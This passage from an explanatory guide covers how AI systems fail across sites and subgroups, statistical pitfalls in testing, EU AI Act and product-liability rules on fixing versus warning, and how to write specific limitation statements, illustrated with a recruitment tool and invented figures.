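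Results on one task are a poor guide to results on another, even when the same developers build the models for both. In *Auto-MD-bench*, the sepsis models that agents built kept only 41% to 63% of their score at a new hospital, while the models they built for a different task kept nearly all of theirs.

A threshold that works at one site may not work at another either. Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model. Each health system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients before using it. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients.

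Moving a model to a new site can also change the kind of error it makes. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases, such as sick patients, that a test catches, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a model that its developers tested on older trauma patients. Sensitivity barely changed, but specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so healthy patients were five times as likely to get a false alarm. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that chest X-ray models typically failed in the same way when moved to another dataset. A radiologist needs to know which error has increased, not only that the model is less accurate on older patients.

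Predicted percentages can also become inaccurate in a new setting. *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models* tested predictions of heart complications after surgery at an independent institution. Its patients were older and had three times the share of emergency operations, and every model underestimated their risk. The area under the curve can miss this kind of error, because a model that underestimates risk can still put patients in roughly the right order.

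Testing a system at a new site can show that performance fell, but not why. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared patients at outside hospitals with similar patients from the original hospitals and found that most of the apparent drop came from differences in the patient populations. When that is the cause, the provider's limitation statement should name the kind of patient for whom the system performs poorly. A warning about "other hospitals" would needlessly alarm some deployers and would not cover the same kind of patient at the original site.

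### Searching for groups nobody suspected

*Slice discovery* is an automated search for groups of inputs, called slices, with unusually high error rates. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition, under which a group qualifies if its error rate exceeds the overall rate by more than a set amount. The paper argues that a hard boundary between members and non-members makes the result sensitive to noise, and instead checks whether errors increase as a property gets stronger. The provider could do this by testing whether rejections rise with the length of the break.

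*CASPER* (2026) describes two well-known tools. Slice Finder tries combinations of recorded features, so it could find "career break and two-column CV" if the provider had recorded both. Domino groups examples that a neural network represents in similar ways, then looks for a phrase that describes each group. It can find a group even if nobody recorded the features that define it, though the phrase may be wrong. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person checks whether selected examples belong to the group, and the answers improve the search.

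Researchers usually score these tools on failures they already know about. One measure in *CB-SLICE* (2026) is how many of the ten most typical examples in a discovered slice belong to the real slice. A high score is encouraging, but a provider can't use it to work out how many weaknesses remain undiscovered in its own product.

A search through hundreds of groups will always turn up a worst one, even if all the errors are random. To check for this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, divide the test cases in two. They use the first part to compare each group's performance gap with the gaps in randomly shuffled groups of the same size. If a group stands out, they measure it again on the second part, where the gap must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points, a minimum they chose in advance.

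Repantis and colleagues tried this on a language model that had to find codes in documents. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when a project's code took three lookups to reach and 7.5% wrong when it took one, and the check confirmed the pattern. On two public sets of questions, an ordinary slice search found groups with high error rates, but the check confirmed none of the properties the researchers had chosen to examine.

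Finding no pattern was weak evidence that none existed, because the samples had only 115 and 150 questions. In simulations, the check confirmed a real gap of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached about 80% only when the gap was at least 36 points. It also reported a pattern in up to 8.5% of simulations that contained none. A standard correction for multiple tests, followed by the same second measurement, did so in under 2%. A small company should probably use the standard correction and keep the second measurement.

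### Inputs unlike the training data

The methods so far measure performance on collected cases. A provider can also build in a detector that compares new inputs with the training data while the system is in use and flags any that look unfamiliar. Researchers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*. A French CV would be an example for the recruitment tool.

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs rely on the model's own uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this confuses doubt about the right label with unfamiliarity. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may be confident that an aeroplane is a cat, because it never had to learn what distinguishes either animal from an aeroplane. When they tested 14 image models with the detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60%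 of unfamiliar ones on average. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was above 90%.

Training a model on examples of unfamiliar images improved detection in most tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures. That loss would be a problem for a hospital with a new scanner, which may produce different-looking images of the same conditions.

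Detectors also raise alarms over harmless differences. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) examined tumour images from two new sites. Images from both sites differed greatly from the original ones, but performance dropped substantially at only one.

No detector of this kind would have found the career-break problem, because career breaks were in the training data and the tool learned from that data to mark them down. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes another weakness within the intended conditions, a rare traffic sign that a driving model never properly learned. For boundaries the provider already knows, such as a CV's language and file format, a simple check would be more reliable than a detector.

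### Three statistical traps

A small test that finds no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. If the tool wrongly rejects none of 60 applicants from a group, its true error rate could still be close to 5%, since at that rate about one in 20 tests of this size would show no errors by chance. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a test without failures is three divided by the number of trials. The provider should therefore say how many cases it tried whenever it reports "no failures observed".

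Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. A test at the 5% level raises one 1 time in 20 when there is no real difference. A provider that tests 40 subgroups this way should expect about two false alarms, and if the tests are independent, it has an 87% chance of at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.125% here. The p-value for the career-break gap is well below that threshold.

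The National Physical Laboratory made no such correction for its 12 main comparisons. If it had, the gap between Black women and Black men would still have been statistically significant, but the overall gap in false matches between women and men would not. As the laboratory points out, corrections also make real gaps easier to miss. If a provider can collect more cases, retesting a group with a suspicious result is better than dismissing the result as chance.

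The third trap concerns how often an alarm is right. This depends on how common the condition is, called its *prevalence*, as well as on the quality of the test:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the share of positive results that are correct depends on how many people have the condition. If 10% have it, the test detects 90 of those 100 people and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so half of the positive results are correct. If only 1% have it, the test detects 9 of those 10 people and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, so about 8% of the positive results are correct.

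The same arithmetic explains the many false sepsis alerts in Wong and colleagues' study. At Michigan, the model had 60% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and 4.1% of visits involved sepsis. With these figures, the formula gives 13% of alerts as correct, as the study found. A provider that reports how often alerts are correct therefore also has to report the prevalence in its test, or a hospital where sepsis is rarer will overestimate how many of its alerts will be correct.

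### Setting the gap that triggers disclosure

A provider should write down and date its threshold for disclosing a performance gap before testing, because once it has seen the results it can find a reason to call the gap slightly too small to mention. The AI Act gives no figure, so the provider has to base the threshold on what a deployer would do with the information. If a recruiter would reread applications from people with long career breaks once their risk of wrongful rejection rose from 7% to 12%, then a gap of 5 percentage points should trigger disclosure.

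More serious harms need lower thresholds, and rare harms are better measured by a ratio than by a difference in percentage points. If a medical tool's fatal error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% in some group of patients, the increase is far too small to meet a 5-point threshold, even though fatal errors are five times as common.

The threshold also determines how many people to test. To detect a 5-point gap four times out of five, the provider would need nearly 300 applicants with long breaks. With 120, it would miss such a gap about half the time, and it found the problem only because the actual gap was much larger.

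The rule must also cover uncertain results. The National Physical Laboratory counted a difference as equitable if it was not statistically significant. At the stricter threshold, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. With only 60 women and 51 men tested, this seven-point gap narrowly missed significance, so it counted as equitable. A provider that used the laboratory's rule for disclosure could avoid reporting such a gap by testing fewer people.

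For the recruitment tool, the provider could instead call a result "poor" if the measured gap is at least 5 points and its 95% interval excludes zero. It would call a result "adequate" only if the whole interval lies below 5 points, and any other result "inconclusive". The table applies this rule to the career-break result and some other invented results.

| Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Gap to everyone else, in points (95% interval) | Result |
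|---|---|---|---|
| Career break over 12 months | 30 of 120 | 18 (11 to 27) | Tested and poor |
| Over 55 | 21 of 300 | −1 (−4 to 2) | Tested and adequate |
| Vocational certificate from abroad | 4 of 25 | 8 (−2 to 27) | Tested, inconclusive |
| Disability | No data | Unknown | Not tested |

The provider could not test the tool on disabled applicants because their CVs rarely mention a disability. If it did not mention this group, an employer might assume the tool worked well for them. If it wrote "not recommended for disabled applicants", the employer might think the provider had found a danger, and might even use the sentence as a reason to reject them. Makers of medical devices face the same choice when they distinguish patients outside a device's indication from patients for whom it is contraindicated.

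The two results also call for different work. An employer that learns that a group is untested can gather its own evidence, for example by asking a disability organisation to help with a trial. For people with career breaks, the evidence already exists, and more testing would only delay a response.

A provider that labels a group "not tested" must still disclose any problems it can foresee, as with French CVs. Next to each untested group, it should record why it didn't test and whether it has reason to expect a problem. For a similar reason, it should include the raw numbers with inconclusive results. An employer that hires many people trained abroad would want to know about the 4 rejections out of 25, and it may have the applications needed to settle the question.

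## When to fix the system, block the use or warn

A provider that knows its recruitment tool wrongly rejects people with career breaks can retrain the model, have the software pass these applications to a person, or tell employers to review them by hand. The last option requires only one sentence in a manual, so many companies would be tempted to choose it. The AI Act allows it only for the risk that remains after the other two.

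### The order in Article 9(5)

Under the European Commission's text of Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

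The provider has to work through all the steps. If it could retrain its model, it may not go straight to the warning just because a warning is cheaper. If it does retrain, it must still disclose any remaining gap.

Makers of machinery have long followed the same order. A company that makes paper cutters first looks for a design without an exposed blade, then fits a guard, and only then prints a label. The guard protects tired and new workers equally well, while the label helps only if a worker reads it, remembers it at the right moment and obeys it. These chances multiply. If 70% of recruiters read a warning, 70% of those remember it when it matters, and 80% of those act on it, the warning works 39% of the time. Training can raise these figures, but if a third of the recruiters leave each year, fewer than half of those trained will still be there after two years.

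How much repair work the law requires is unclear. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and lawmakers softened this to what is technically feasible. The final wording does not mention cost, so read literally, it would require a provider to pay for any repair that engineers could carry out. Teichmann instead reads the provision as requiring risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a provider may stop when the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This reading is more workable, and courts may well adopt it because EU law generally requires burdens to be proportionate. But it lets a provider argue that a repair is too expensive, using cost figures that only the provider has.

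CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management has a clause on the "hierarchy of risk control" and another on verifying that the measures work. The draft defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. Under that definition, the provider of the recruitment tool would not have to try a method that researchers published last month, but it could hardly refuse to correct its training data, which is an ordinary remedy.

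Teichmann concludes that nobody should deploy a system when no combination of measures makes its risk acceptable. The provider could instead narrow the intended purpose until the remaining risk is acceptable, if customers are likely to respect the narrower purpose.

### Three measures for career breaks

To retrain the tool, the provider could replace the old verdicts in its training data with new ones from recruiters who cannot see the dates. Deleting the "career break" field would probably not work, because the model could infer the break from the employment dates. Retraining costs the provider more than the other measures and may close only part of the gap. It may also move errors to another group, so the provider has to repeat its subgroup tests.

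Alternatively, the software could look for breaks of more than 12 months and list those applications, without a score, for the recruiter to read. If 6% of 250 applicants have such a break, she gets 15 extra applications, which take 45 minutes at three minutes each. This approach fails if the software misses a break, for example in a two-column CV. It also fails if the recruiter distrusts breaks as much as the people who trained the tool did, so she may need guidance on how to judge these applications.

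The provider could also write, "Read every application with a career break of more than 12 months yourself." To find those 15 applications, the recruiter would have to look through the 210 that she would otherwise never open, which is the work she uses the tool to avoid. At half a minute each, the search would take an hour and three quarters, before she had read any of them properly.

The table compares the measures for 1,000 qualified applicants with long breaks. It uses the 25% error rate from the provider's test and assumes that a careful recruiter wrongly rejects 7%. The other figures are also invented.

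| Measure | Assumption | Wrongly rejected | If the recruiter forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 250 | |
| Warn employers | Recruiters follow the warning for 40% of these applicants | 178 | The tool ranks the applicant too low and nobody notices |
| Send to a person | The software recognises 90% of the breaks | 88 | The applications stay on a list she can see |
| Retrain | The error rate falls to 10% | 100 | It makes no difference |
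| Retrain and send to a person | Both of the above | 73 | Unread applications stay on the list |

With these figures, sending applications to a person prevents slightly more errors than retraining does. The provider should still retrain the software, because this also helps applicants whose breaks it fails to detect and takes none of the recruiter's time. A warning would prevent as many errors as the list only if recruiters followed it nine times in ten.

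The last column matters as much as the numbers. If the recruiter forgets the warning, the ranking on her screen looks the same, but if she neglects the list, she can see that it is full. The provider could also prevent her from closing the vacancy until she has dealt with the list.

A warning is the right measure when only the deployer can recognise the condition or respond to it. Epic, for example, cannot speed up a hospital's laboratory or find another way to monitor patients who have no score. But record software normally has the blood count once the laboratory returns it, so in principle it could display "no score yet" until then instead of an erratic number. Nurses would then not have to remember which scores to discard.

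### Blocks in the software

An *input check* examines an input before the model processes it. The recruitment tool could accept only CVs that are in German and, if scanned, have a resolution of at least 150 dots per inch. Such checks take little effort and are fairly reliable because the conditions are simple. The provider must also decide what happens to files that fail. If the software rejects a French CV and nobody reads it, the applicant loses her chance just as she would with a bad score from the tool. When a check blocks an input from a person, someone or another procedure must therefore take over, and a message must inform the recruiter of this.

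With *abstention*, the system gives no output when it estimates that its chance of being wrong is too high. The provider can set the limit by comparing costs. If a wrongful rejection is 20 times as bad as the trouble of having a person read the application, and that person would judge it correctly, the system should abstain whenever the chance of a wrongful rejection exceeds one in 20:

abstain if (chance of error × cost of an error) > cost of a human decision

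Suppose the tool makes 80 errors in 1,000 applications, and 50 of them are among the 200 applications where its confidence is lowest. If it abstains on those 200, it makes 30 errors in the remaining 800, and its error rate falls from 8% to 3.75%. The provider should report this rate together with the share of applications the tool still scores, here 80%. Otherwise the provider could advertise a very low error rate for a tool that handles only the easy cases.

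Abstention depends on the tool's estimate of its own uncertainty, so it would do little for applicants with career breaks, whom the tool has probably learned to mark down with confidence. A fixed rule would send all their applications to a person, however confident the tool is.

A *location limit* confines a system to places where the provider considers it safe. Some drones, for example, will not take off near airports. The one-page label for a sepsis model described earlier ruled out use in intensive care "without further evaluation". Software could enforce this by keeping the alert off in intensive care until an administrator records that the hospital has evaluated the model there. The recruitment tool's provider could require every vacancy to have a place of work in Germany.

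Software can enforce a limit only if it can detect when the limit applies. It can check which ward a patient is in, but not why a manager wants a set of scores. If he uploads 30 CVs, he may be hiring or choosing whom to make redundant. The software might detect that all 30 people list his company as their current employer, but he could delete that line from each CV.

People also find ways around blocks, especially ones that stop a lot of harmless work. If the software refuses a scanned CV, a recruiter may retype it and introduce mistakes. If the provider lets users override a block, it should require a reason and log it. Frequent overrides would show either that the block is too strict or that customers are using the product in ways the provider didn't plan for.

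### Excluding a use on paper

Where software cannot recognise a use, the provider can still exclude it in its terms of service. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026, cover such exclusions in a separate document on general principles. The Commission would not accept an exclusion that the provider's own marketing contradicts. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

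Suppose a company sells software for analysing documents. Its terms prohibit using the product for recruitment, but its website describes how a haulage firm used it to shortlist drivers. Under the draft, the product would be high-risk. Deleting the story would not be enough if the company still advertised the product for "any document and any decision". The company would have to repeat the exclusion in its sales material and manual. Blocking the software from ranking CVs would also help its case, because the feasibility of the excluded use is a factor under the draft, and the block would make that use less feasible.

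*Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups object to the draft because it leaves legal uncertainties and could cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. The objection is stronger for a general assistant, which people buy because it can do many things, than for document software whose advertising mentions hiring. The makers of both can exclude the Act's listed high-risk uses in a paragraph, but it is harder to make sure that no salesperson or customer story contradicts that paragraph.

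The guidelines will not bind anyone even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance company, notes in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that authorities will start from them, so a provider that departs from them needs to document its reasons. The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned, and the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by 5 December.

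Excluding a use achieves less when the system is already high-risk. If the provider of the recruitment tool rules out redundancy decisions, using the tool for them falls outside its intended purpose but is still reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must still reduce the risk where it can and warn about the risk that remains.

### Liability for injuries in the EU

EU law gives a provider little reason to expect that a warning will protect it in court if its AI system causes physical injury. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, covers products first supplied from 9 December 2026. Its recitals, in a text from the Council of the EU, confirm that software is a product and that AI providers count as manufacturers. Liability does not depend on fault, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company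 was careless.

Countries have to turn the directive into national law, and many have been slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, and five, including Greece and Spain, had made no known public progress.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. Warnings therefore count, but under recital 31 of the Council of the EU's text, they cannot make "an otherwise defective product safe", and a company cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use also includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's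 lapse of concentration.

Suppose a patient with sepsis arrives at a European hospital. The software gives a low score, and a busy nurse relies on it although the manual says to disregard the score when no blood count is available. The provider would argue that, given the manual, nobody was entitled to expect an accurate score. The patient would reply that nurses predictably overlook such instructions and that the software could have withheld the score. Recital 31 favours the patient, particularly if the block would have been easy to build. The provider's argument would be much stronger if no design could have prevented the error.

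The patient could also cite the rule that, for products meant to prevent damage, a court must consider any failure to do so, such as a smoke alarm not sounding. A missed case of sepsis would not be decisive by itself, because the public can hardly expect an alert to catch every case.

Other rules in the directive make it risky for a provider to choose a warning over a repair. If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a record that it knew about the problem and decided not to build the block. A court must also presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, though the provider may rebut this presumption. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the presumption could cover a provider that skipped a feasible repair as well as one that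 left out a warning.

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. This standard is objective, so the defence would not help a provider that never tested its system on a particular group. Reed Smith notes that countries may depart from this defence and that Finland will continue to exclude it.

The provider also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the nurse. Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. Article 15 prevents the manufacturer from excluding that liability by contract. National law determines whether the manufacturer can later recover some of the money from the hospital.

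The directive offers little help to the rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under recital 24, discrimination and purely economic loss do not by themselves create liability. She would have to rely on discrimination law, and her claim would normally be against the employer.

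### Failure to warn in American courts

American product liability law varies by state, but an injured person can usually claim that a product was defectively designed, that its maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about, or both. The AI cases of 2025 and 2026 have mostly been about chatbots and suicide. In these cases, the company supplied the chatbot to the person who died, with no deployer in between.

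In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. According to the legal services company Darrow, she argued that the product was unreasonably dangerous for minors and that the company should have warned users or their parents. The company replied that Character.AI was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that a federal court in Florida let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. According to Futurism, these included the product liability claims. The court did not decide whether a warning was missing or would have helped.

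George Mason University (2026) lists seven lawsuits from 2025 in California state courts alleging that OpenAI caused or contributed to users' suicides. Zane Shamblin's parents also sued OpenAI, pleading both defective design and failure to warn, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). They allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human when no human was there, and then continued the conversation itself. If so, the message may have been worse than none, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. A provider that builds a handover into its product has to test that a person receives the conversation.

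Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Seeborg refused in 2026 to put a federal case on hold for a related state case. One reason was that whether a company failed to warn depends on the specific risks it knew about, and these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The decision was procedural, but on this reasoning a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would probably be a weak defense against either kind of claim.

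Courts have yet to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, whether it caused a death that may have had many causes, and whether the First Amendment protects its output. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the Washington think tank AEI, lists these questions and argues that the First Amendment does protect the output. That protection would probably defeat most of these legal claims. In *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech.

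Causation is especially hard to prove in a failure-to-warn claim because the plaintiff generally has to show that a warning would have changed what happened. Evidence that people ignore warnings helps a company argue that one would have made no difference, but it also strengthens a claim that the company should have changed the design.

### Whether disclosure burdens deployers unfairly

Deployers can fairly complain that a warning gives each of them work that a single repair by the provider would avoid. Following the warning about career breaks takes a recruiter about two and a half hours per vacancy, including the search. If 400 employers each fill 20 vacancies a year, that adds up to 20,000 hours. Even if retraining took the provider's staff 3,000 hours, it would take far less time overall. But the provider does not pay for the recruiters' time, and an employer that skips the work breaches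 Article 26.

Deployers also have little power to object. A small employer cannot inspect the model and may already have bought the product by the time it reads the manual.

The employer, however, chose the tool, benefits from it and decides how much time its recruiters have. It would be responsible for its hiring decisions even without software. Without the disclosure, it could still face discrimination claims but would not know where to look for the problem. Some duties, such as staffing a hospital ward, must fall to the deployer because the provider cannot carry them out.

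The law also limits how much responsibility a provider can pass on. Under Article 9(5), it cannot substitute a warning for a feasible repair, and under the Product Liability Directive, it remains liable to people injured by a defective product. In most American states, by contrast, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can satisfy their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then has to protect the patient.

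The deployers' complaint is strongest where the harm is an unfair decision, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover that kind of harm. A rejected applicant will normally sue the employer, and the provider's warning will help her prove that the employer knew about the problem. An authority may fine the provider, but the employer may have to pay the compensation. The employer could try to recover the money from the provider, but the provider's standard terms may well rule that out.

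A warning is fair to deployers if the provider has already made the repairs it reasonably could and the deployer can act on the warning. An employer can follow the instruction "Read the 15 applications on this list before you close the vacancy". If the provider instead writes "ensure that the tool does not disadvantage carers" in the manual, it is asking the employer to fix a model that only the provider can change.

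## How to write a limitation statement

Once a provider has fixed what it reasonably can, it has to tell deployers about the failures that remain. Many providers would write something like "Results may be less accurate for some groups," which doesn't tell a recruiter which applicants to worry about or what to do for them, so she will probably carry on as before.

### The parts of a statement

Makers of physical products have more experience with warning users. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) reviewed two decades of experiments in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* and identified four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. Those are enough for a drum of acid, which is always corrosive. An AI system fails only in some cases, and retraining can change which ones. A limitation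 statement therefore also needs to include the conditions under which the system fails, a way to recognise them, and the evidence for the failure, with its date and the version tested.

Suppose the provider of the recruitment tool has not yet retrained its model, but the software now lists applicants with long career breaks separately and does not score them. The figures come from the provider's subgroup test.

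| Part | What the reader needs to know | Recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | When the system fails | The applicant has a career break of more than 12 months |
| Recognition | How to tell that the condition applies | The software puts these applications on a separate list |
| Failure and frequency | What goes wrong, and how often | The tool ranked 30 of 120 qualified applicants too low, compared with 130 of 1,880 others |
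| People harmed | Who bears the consequences | Carers, people returning from illness and others with long breaks |
| Action | What to do instead | Read every application on the list before closing the vacancy |
| Evidence | How the provider knows, and for which version | Test of 2,000 qualified applicants, version 2.4, October 2026 |

Readers need each part of the statement. A city council cannot use it in a fundamental rights assessment unless it identifies the people harmed. An employer that has since installed version 2.6 needs the version number to see that the 25% error rate may be out of date. Readers also need the comparison with other applicants, because a tool that ranked a quarter of all applicants too low would have a different problem.

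According to Wogalter and colleagues, a writer can leave out part of a warning if another part makes it obvious. For example, a "Wet floor" sign doesn't need to mention that people can slip. A limitation statement should always include its evidence, because the evidence is never obvious, but a short notice can link to it.

### Conditions the reader can see

A limitation statement is useless to a reader who cannot tell when it applies. "The tool is less reliable for CVs unlike those in its training data" may be true, but a recruiter who has never seen the training data cannot tell which CVs those are. A nurse has the same problem with a warning that a sepsis alert is unreliable "in early sepsis", because she uses the alert to find out who has sepsis. She can only ignore the warning or apply it to every patient.

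Microsoft's *Image Analysis transparency note*, written for companies that build on its software for labelling and searching pictures, contains a good limitation statement and a bad one. The good one says that the search function "will always return a result", even when the collection contains no relevant picture. For example, a search for dogs in a backyard may return pictures of people. Users can recognise this failure at once, and developers can see why a program should not treat a result as proof that a matching picture exists. The bad one says that Microsoft's AI tools "may not be appropriate for use in every industry or scenario". This is true of any product, so readers can't tell from it whether their own industry is unsuitable.

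If the user cannot see the condition, the software may be able to show it, as the separate list does for career breaks. But if the software misses one break in ten, no instruction will help the recruiter find the applicants it missed. The provider should still disclose the miss rate so the employer can decide whether it is acceptable.

A limitation statement can also name something visible that often accompanies the hidden condition. Suppose a scan-reading tool fails when patients move slightly, which blurs the image too little for staff to notice. This happens to 50 patients in 1,000. The provider could tell the hospital to recheck the scans of all children under five, who make up 200 of the 1,000 patients and 40 of the 50 who moved. Staff would then recheck 160 unblurred scans and still miss 10 blurred ones. The hospital needs both numbers to decide whether this is worthwhile.

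Some conditions have no visible sign. CVs rarely mention a disability, and an employer should not try to guess. The provider can instead recommend a measure that covers everyone, such as letting any applicant ask for a person to read their application.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the explanations that accompany automated decisions. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would get the loan if she increased her savings to a certain amount. She will assume that saving more than that would also work, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false, and she cannot check.

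For each fact about the applicant, the researchers therefore calculate a range within which the model would still approve the loan, then translate the ranges into ordinary language. In their example, based on German credit data, the advice to save 100 Deutschmarks holds as long as the applicant saves more than that and does not open a checking account. It may fail if her job or number of dependents changes. She knows all of this about herself. It is fair that the bank has to do the calculations, because only the bank has the model.

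### Three rewritten statements

The statements below, their products and their figures are all invented. The first replaces "Results may be less accurate for some groups":

> Before you close a vacancy, read every application on the "Career breaks" list. The tool does not score applicants with a break of more than 12 months. In our test, it ranked 30 of 120 qualified people with such breaks too low (25%), compared with 130 of 1,880 others (7%). If you skip the list, carers and people returning from illness may lose a fair chance of the job. The software misses about 1 break in 10 and scores those applicants as usual. (Version 2.4, October 2026)

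The recruiter's task comes first because some readers will stop after one sentence. The last sentence before the version number is uncomfortable for the provider, but without it the employer would believe the list is complete.

The second product looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and alerts a radiologist, who then reads those images before the others. Its manual originally warned that "image quality may affect performance":

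> If the patient was lying down for the X-ray, send the image to the urgent queue yourself, even if there is no alert. The software missed 18 of 60 collapsed lungs in these images (30%), compared with 12 of 240 when the patient was upright (5%). Patients who are too ill to stand are most at risk. The radiographer marks these images "supine". (Version 5.1, three hospitals, September 2026)

The phrase "image quality" would have led staff to look for blurred images, but an X-ray of a patient lying down can be sharp. The new version also covers an error the radiologist would not notice, because when the system misses a problem in a lung, it sends no alert and the image stays in its usual place in the queue.

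The third product is a camera that makes a forklift truck brake when somebody is in its way. The weak version was "Detection may be reduced in certain operating conditions":

> DANGER. If the load is higher than the yellow line on the mast, the camera cannot see people in front of the truck. A person could be crushed. Drive in reverse and look where you are going. With high loads, the truck hit the test dummy in 23 of 50 trials. With lower loads, it hit none in 200. (Version 3.0, August 2026)

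The manufacturer painted the line because few drivers will measure a load. It was also right to give the number of trials, since no collisions in 200 trials is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1.5%. But if a second camera would have shown what was behind the load, the manufacturer should have fitted one before writing the limitation statement.

Research on physical warnings supports this degree of detail. Wogalter and colleagues compare an explicit warning, "Severe lung injury can result", with a general one, "You could be injured". Across several studies, people who read more explicit warnings understood the hazard better, thought it more dangerous and more often intended to be careful. Some studies found that they also used protective equipment more. In the thesis *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, Smith also found greater compliance with an explicit warning on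 a product than with a general one.

General warnings may even reassure people. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that some of the 52 people in an exploratory survey took a standard AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. This is weak evidence, because the survey was small and relied on people's own ratings.

An explicit statement can still use words its readers don't know. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 85 adults found most of the common warnings on medicine bottles confusing. The study recommended replacing "external" with "on your skin", and "prolonged or excessive exposure" with "limit your time in the sun". Similarly, a provider writing for a hospital ward should replace "reduced sensitivity in supine projections" with "misses more collapsed lungs when the patient is lying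 down".

### Prohibition or caution

A provider should prohibit a use if no check by the user could make it safe. For example, it should prohibit using the pneumonia model to decide whether to send patients with asthma home. A caution is enough when the user has independent evidence, as a nurse does when she examines a patient after a sepsis alert.

The prohibition can be narrow. The X-ray software is bad at ruling out a collapsed lung when the patient is lying down, but its alerts on those images may still be right. If the manufacturer banned the software for all patients lying down, the hospital would avoid the 18 misses but lose the correct alerts for 42 of the 60 collapsed lungs. It is better to prohibit only the conclusion that no alert means no collapsed lung.

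Providers have to use the verb to distinguish a prohibition from a caution, with "Do not use" for a prohibition and "Check" or "Read" for a caution. Signal words cannot make this distinction. Wogalter and colleagues found that people consistently rank DANGER as the most serious signal word and NOTICE as the least, but do not clearly distinguish WARNING from CAUTION.

A prohibition should also give its reason. Microsoft clearly tells customers not to use its image software for medical diagnosis, but explains only that it did not design the software for this purpose and grants no licence for it. A hospital can tell from this that it would be responsible if something went wrong, but not whether the software misreads X-rays or whether anyone has tested it on them. A statement such as "We have not tested it on medical images" or "It missed half the fractures in our test" would give the hospital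 this information, and would probably deter more people than a licence term.

### Numbers and words

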